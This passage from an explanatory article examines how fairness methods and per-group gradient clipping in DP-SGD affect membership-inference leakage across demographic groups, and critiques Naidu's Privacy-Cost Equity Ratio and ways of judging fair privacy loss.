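Since groups with larger average gradients tended to leak more in their audit, Yang and colleagues developed DP-SGD-S, which gives such groups a shorter clipping length and therefore less influence on the model. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch, compute each record's gradient, and shorten any gradient longer than 1 to that length.
2. Average the shortened gradients over the whole batch and over each group's records in it, adding random noise to every sum.
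3. Set each group's clipping length by comparing the batch's average with the group's.
4. Clip each original gradient to its group's clipping length.
5. Add noise scaled to the longest clipping length of any group, and update the parameters as in DP-SGD.

With $\hat g_B$ for the batch's noisy average and $\hat g_k$ for that of group k, the group's clipping length is

$$C_k = C\cdot\min\!\left(\tau,\ \frac{\lVert \hat g_B\rVert}{\lVert \hat g_k\rVert}\right),$$

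where C is the standard clipping length and τ is a cap, set at 2 by default.

Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of records from two groups, whose average gradients point the same way and have lengths of 1 and 0.2. The batch's average gradient then has a length of 0.6. If C is 10, the first group's clipping length is 6. The second group's would be 30, but the cap reduces it to 20. The noise in step 5 is scaled to 20, so the published epsilon holds for both groups.

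The averages in step 2 come from private data, so using them without noise would leak information. Yang and colleagues add noise about ten times as large as the noise scale in step 5, which keeps the extra privacy loss negligible. But this much noise could drown out the averages. Their logistic regression for MNIST digits has 7,850 parameters, so even if the noise scale in step 5 were only 0.5, the noise in step 2 would have a total length of about 440. The sum of the 256 gradients in a batch has a length of at most 256, and the sum of the 26 or so for one digit has a length of at most about 26. The clipping lengths would then mostly reflect how many of a group's records were in the batch, so the code may calculate them differently from the published steps.

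The table gives the gap between the most and least exposed groups, in percentage points of attack advantage, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

| Data | DP-SGD, ε = 10 | DP-SGD-S, ε = 10 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 | DP-SGD-S, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.27 (84.9%) | 0.16 (84.9%) | 0.20 (84.8%) | 0.11 (84.6%) |
| Law students | 0.59 (89.7%) | 0.43 (89.6%) | 0.39 (89.6%) | 0.21 (89.6%) |
| UTKFace | 1.19 (86.8%) | 0.74 (84.6%) | 0.24 (81.6%) | 0.27 (81.4%) |
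| MNIST | 3.54 (94.5%) | 2.92 (92.6%) | 1.83 (89.1%) | 1.55 (88.6%) |

At an epsilon of 10, the method narrowed the gap on all four datasets. Accuracy barely fell on the Adult and law student data, and fell by about 2 points on the two image datasets.

A trainer could also narrow the gap by lowering epsilon, which gives everyone a stronger privacy guarantee. On MNIST, lowering epsilon from 10 to 1 with ordinary DP-SGD narrowed the gap by about 0.32 points for each point of accuracy lost, compared with about 0.33 for DP-SGD-S. On UTKFace, the figures were 0.18 and 0.20. With two simpler models on MNIST, the lower epsilon did better. These comparisons are rough, partly because the image models used different training settings at the two epsilons. Still, they leave it unclear whether a separate clipping length for each group achieves anything on images that a lower epsilon wouldn't. The Adult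 results favor DP-SGD-S more, since its gap at an epsilon of 10 was slightly smaller than DP-SGD's at 1.

The method failed on UTKFace at an epsilon of 1, where the average gap rose from 0.24 to 0.27. The rise could be due to chance, because the second figure has a standard deviation of 0.10. A lower epsilon requires more noise, which may have caused the failure by making the group averages less reliable. The smallest ethnic group has only about 18 photographs in a typical batch. More generally, the method requires the trainer to know each person's group, and a hospital may not have recorded its patients' ethnicity.

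### Training for equal error rates

Trainers who want a model to treat groups fairly usually check its predictions rather than its leakage. One common standard, equalized odds, requires the model to have the same error rate in every group among people with the same true label. Chang and Shokri enforced it by training a model repeatedly, adjusting the penalty for each group's errors until the error rates on the training data matched. They then measured leakage in the disadvantaged subgroup, which they defined as the one where the unconstrained model was least accurate.

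In the law student data, this subgroup was the people with the unfavorable label in the larger racial group, presumably white students. They made up 2.7% of the data, or about 225 training records. When Chang and Shokri imposed the constraint on a decision tree, the attack's accuracy on this subgroup rose from 71.1% to 81.8%. The tree's accuracy rose from 43.4% to 54.3% on the subgroup's training records, but only from 10.8% to 11.8% on new ones. So the tree had mostly memorized more of these students' records and learned little about students like them. The largest difference in error rates between the racial groups was 0.2 points on the training data and 11.2 points on new data.

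The constraint also changed which racial group leaked more among people with the unfavorable label. Without the constraint, the attack was slightly more accurate on the smaller group, at 72.6%, but with it the attack was more accurate on the larger group, at 81.8% compared with 74.5% for the smaller group. This reversal occurred without differential privacy, but it affects only a small part of the majority. Averaged over both labels, the smaller group still leaked more.

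The constraint's effect on leakage depends on how much the model can memorize. For the same subgroup, the constraint raised the attack's accuracy by 2 points when the tree was limited to five questions in a row, by 11 points at a limit of ten, and by about 8 points, from 87.4% to 95.5%, at a limit of 15.

A trainer can also equalize error rates by adjusting a finished model's predictions. Chang and Shokri compared this with their main method on artificial data. In the table, the disadvantaged subgroup is a small part of the minority, and the comparison subgroup is the part of the majority with the same label.

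| Method | Disadvantaged subgroup: accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Attack accuracy | Comparison subgroup: accuracy on new records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 52.2% | 39.1% | 63.9% | 84.7% |
| Constraint during training | 80.1% | 49.2% | 68.8% | 79.2% |
| Correction after training | 48.4% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 47.9% |

The correction after training reduced leakage, but it achieved equality mainly by making the model much worse for the comparison subgroup. The constraint during training gave the disadvantaged subgroup a gain of 10 points on new records but 28 points on training records, and an attacker can exploit that difference.

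### Fair image models that leaked less

*When Fairness Meets Privacy* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported the opposite effect for neural networks that classify photographs of faces. In one test, networks learned to recognize smiles from nine times as many photographs of one gender as of the other. A fairness method that trains on blends of the data from both groups reduced the gap in error rates between men and women from 21.7 to 5.6 percentage points and raised overall accuracy from 87.6% to 90.5%. The accuracy of an attack based on the networks' confidence fell from 59.8% to 53.2%. A likelihood ratio attack at a false positive rate of 0.1% found 0.2% of members, down from 0.6%.

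The fairer networks were less confident about most of their training images, so members looked more like non-members. In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also tested whether an attacker could infer a person's gender. Against the fairer network, an attacker who saw only the predictions did no better than guessing. An attacker with access to the network's internal representation of the image was right 82.9% of the time, almost as often as on the original network.

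These results don't show that the smaller group leaked less, because the attack figures combine both groups. If the attack's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 52% on the 90% of people in the larger group but rose to 64% on the others, the overall accuracy would be 53.2%, the reported figure. The attacks may also have missed some leakage, as standard attacks did in the tests by Purkait and colleagues. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the confidence attack on the smile networks found almost no members, whether or not the network was fair.

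Tian and colleagues also found a risk in correcting a biased model. An attacker who saved the old model's predictions can compare them with the new ones. The correction changes the model's confidence differently on training images than on other images, so the change gives evidence of membership. The table shows the results for three collections of face photographs.

| Data | Confidence attack on the old model | On the fairer model | On both |
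|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 59.8% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| UTKFace | 58.5% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| FairFace | 63.6% | 63.3% | 65.2% |

An attacker with only the old model could already achieve most of the combined attack's success. Comparing it with the corrected model added 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points. The relative gain was larger for a likelihood ratio attack at a false positive rate of 0.1%, where having both models roughly doubled the share of members found, from 0.6% to 1.2% on CelebA. Releasing a corrected model therefore can't undo the leakage from the old one. DP-SGD at an epsilon of 0.85 reduced the combined confidence attack's success on CelebA from 60.6% to 53.4%. A company that trains both versions privately on the same people still has to count both releases, because their epsilons add up.

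### Why the results differ

A fairness method can bring a disadvantaged group's error rate closer to everyone else's in several ways. The model may memorize the group's training records, which raises the group's leakage. It may become less accurate or less confident for other groups, which usually lowers their leakage. Or it may learn a pattern that also holds for new members of the disadvantaged group, so accuracy can improve without extra leakage. Chang and Shokri's decision trees had few training records and mostly memorized them. The smile networks drew on a collection of more than 200,000 photographs, and their accuracy on new images improved.

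These effects can compete in reweighting, which counts each minority record several times. Suleymanov and colleagues point out that a heavier weight increases a record's influence on the model, but a model that fits the record better has a smaller gradient for it. If a record's weight is four and the better fit halves its gradient, its influence doubles. If the gradient shrinks by 80%, its influence falls to 0.8 times the original. Adding artificial records for a small group can also dilute the influence of each real record, but only if the artificial records contain new information and aren't near copies of real ones.

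No method consistently reduced leakage across models and datasets in their experiments. The approach Chang and Shokri used gave the largest reductions for random forests but did poorly on single decision trees and neural networks. Reweighting reduced leakage slightly for the simpler models, and a method that alters the input features sometimes raised leakage and sometimes lowered it. A correction after training kept attack accuracy close to random guessing, but it moved errors between groups unpredictably. The fairness methods changed overall accuracy by at most 3 points, but they changed accuracy on individual subgroups by up to 33 points. The smallest subgroups generally remained the most exposed.

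The most useful warning sign for someone training a model is a group's accuracy rising much faster on its training records than on new ones. Chang and Shokri's law student results show this pattern, which an average over all students would hide.

### What would count as fair

One view is that every group should lose the same amount of privacy. People who contribute records to the same model have a reasonable claim to the same protection. Yang and colleagues' measure fits this view because it is the gap between the most and least exposed groups, and its ideal value is zero. But the gap doesn't show how much privacy anyone loses, and it would also be zero if an attacker could identify every person in the data.

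Naidu argues that a group that involuntarily loses more privacy should be compensated with proportionally more benefit from the model. Naidu presents this as a second-best solution for cases where a trainer can't equalize the losses, and says that DP-SGD offers no control over how much a model memorizes about each group. Clipping by group weakens that argument, because it gives the trainer at least some control. The compensation may also go to the wrong people, because Naidu measures benefit on people outside the training data, while the privacy loss falls on those inside it. For example, a woman whose biography leaks isn't helped when the model correctly labels another woman a professor.

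Under a third view, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, the best arrangement is the one that leaves the worst-off group as well off as possible. Naidu considers this view better suited to designing rules in advance than to assessing harm that has already happened. But Naidu's own procedure is to compare models trained with different privacy budgets and choose one. A hospital that does this before releasing a model can still decide who will bear the risk, so the worst-off group's claim to priority applies. The hospital would also have to decide what makes a group worst off, since a group with little leakage may get little benefit from the model.

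### The equity ratio

Naidu turns the compensation view into a number, the Privacy-Cost Equity Ratio:

$$\mathrm{PCER}_g = \frac{R_g}{\max(\delta_g,\ \eta)} .$$

Here R is the share of group g that gets a positive prediction, and δ (unrelated to the delta of differential privacy) is the group's overfitting gap, which stands in for its privacy loss. The floor η, normally 0.001, prevents division by zero. The ratio follows the psychologist J. Stacy Adams, who proposed in 1963 that people judge fairness by comparing their own ratio of what they get to what they put in with other people's. A model is equitable in this sense if every group has the same ratio.

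In the online biographies, the ratio of benefit to privacy loss without private training was about 29 for men and 7.5 for women, because the model labeled fewer women as professors and overfitted their records more. Two groups with different overfitting gaps can't have both equal ratios and equal rates of positive predictions, so an auditor has to choose between the two standards.

For COMPAS, Naidu reports a persistent "double disadvantage" for African-American defendants, who supposedly lose more privacy and also get worse predictions. At an epsilon of 5, their ratio exceeded other defendants' by 169 (95% confidence interval roughly 106 to 230). But both groups had the same average overfitting gap at this epsilon, 0.65 points, so the difference in the ratios comes mainly from the predictions. The model predicted reoffending 22.9 percentage points more often for African-American defendants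 than for others.

The difference of 169 depends mostly on the floor of 0.001. Dividing 0.229 by the average overfitting gap of 0.0065 gives only about 35. But the gap varied widely between training runs, and whenever a group's gap was below the floor, the formula divided by 0.001 instead. These runs dominate the average. The table shows what happens when Naidu changes the floor.

| Floor η | Difference in equity ratios | Difference in prediction rates divided by η |
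|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,562 | 2,290 |
| 0.001 | 169 | 229 |
| 0.01 | 19.9 | 22.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Naidu's own rule is that a result reflects the floor if it grows in proportion as the floor shrinks. Here, each tenfold cut in the floor multiplies the difference by 8.5 to 9.2. Naidu accepts the result because African-American defendants have the higher ratio at every floor, but that would also be true if the ratio contained no information about privacy. Even without a floor, a small denominator can exaggerate trivial differences. If two groups have equal prediction rates and gaps of 0.01 and 0.02 points, one ratio is twice the other, although an attacker learns almost nothing about either group.

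Another problem with the COMPAS result is that a positive prediction, which the ratio treats as a benefit, means that the model expects the defendant to reoffend. Courts may treat such a person more harshly, so the prediction is a harm. If the model predicts reoffending for 55% of one group and 32% of another, and both have a gap of 0.65 points, the ratios are about 85 and 49. Raising the first group's gap to 1.12 points would make the ratios equal, so an auditor who relied on them would conclude that the model had become fairer, even though the group with more harmful predictions had also lost more privacy. Naidu acknowledges that the ratio measures harm in this setting and needs a different interpretation. Counting predictions that a person will not reoffend would at least make the numerator a benefit.

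Naidu also warns that a company could misuse the ratio by arguing that lower leakage compensates a group for getting fewer favorable predictions. Naidu rejects that argument, but it follows easily from a formula that lets privacy be traded for favorable predictions.

### Exposing the better-protected group more

Suppose a hospital has records from 900 majority patients and 100 minority patients, and can choose between four ways of training its model.

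| Training | Attack advantage, majority | Attack advantage, minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current method | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| More exposure for the majority | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Protection shifted to the minority | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| More noise for everyone | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The second option makes leakage equal, but it harms 900 patients and helps nobody. Someone could argue that a majority with more at stake would press the hospital for better protection. But the majority patients would lose privacy immediately for a speculative benefit, and they have done nothing to deserve that loss. Neither the minority's claim to compensation nor its claim to priority supports this option, because it does not reduce the minority's leakage.

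The third option is harder to judge because the minority gains. The attacker's average advantage falls by 0.03 for the minority and rises by 0.02 for the majority. Since the majority is nine times as large, the leakage added across all patients is six times the leakage removed. Someone who gives strict priority to the worst-off group would still accept this shift, unlike someone who wants to minimize total leakage. The case for it is stronger if the hospital caused the disparity, for example by choosing training settings that suited only the majority, because the majority's leakage was then low partly due to choices that left the minority more exposed.

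Adding more noise makes the model leak less about both groups than any other option, but the gap between the groups is wider than under the second and third options. This is the best choice for both groups if only leakage matters, but a hospital that looked only at the gap would reject it. The hospital would also have to compare accuracy, because the noise might make the model useless for the minority.

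The choice may rarely be this stark in practice. In 15 of the 16 settings where Yang and colleagues tested their method, no group's leakage rose, and the main drawback was lower accuracy. But a smaller gap can mean either that the minority gained protection or that the majority lost it, so a trainer who reports one should also publish each group's leakage and accuracy before and after the change.
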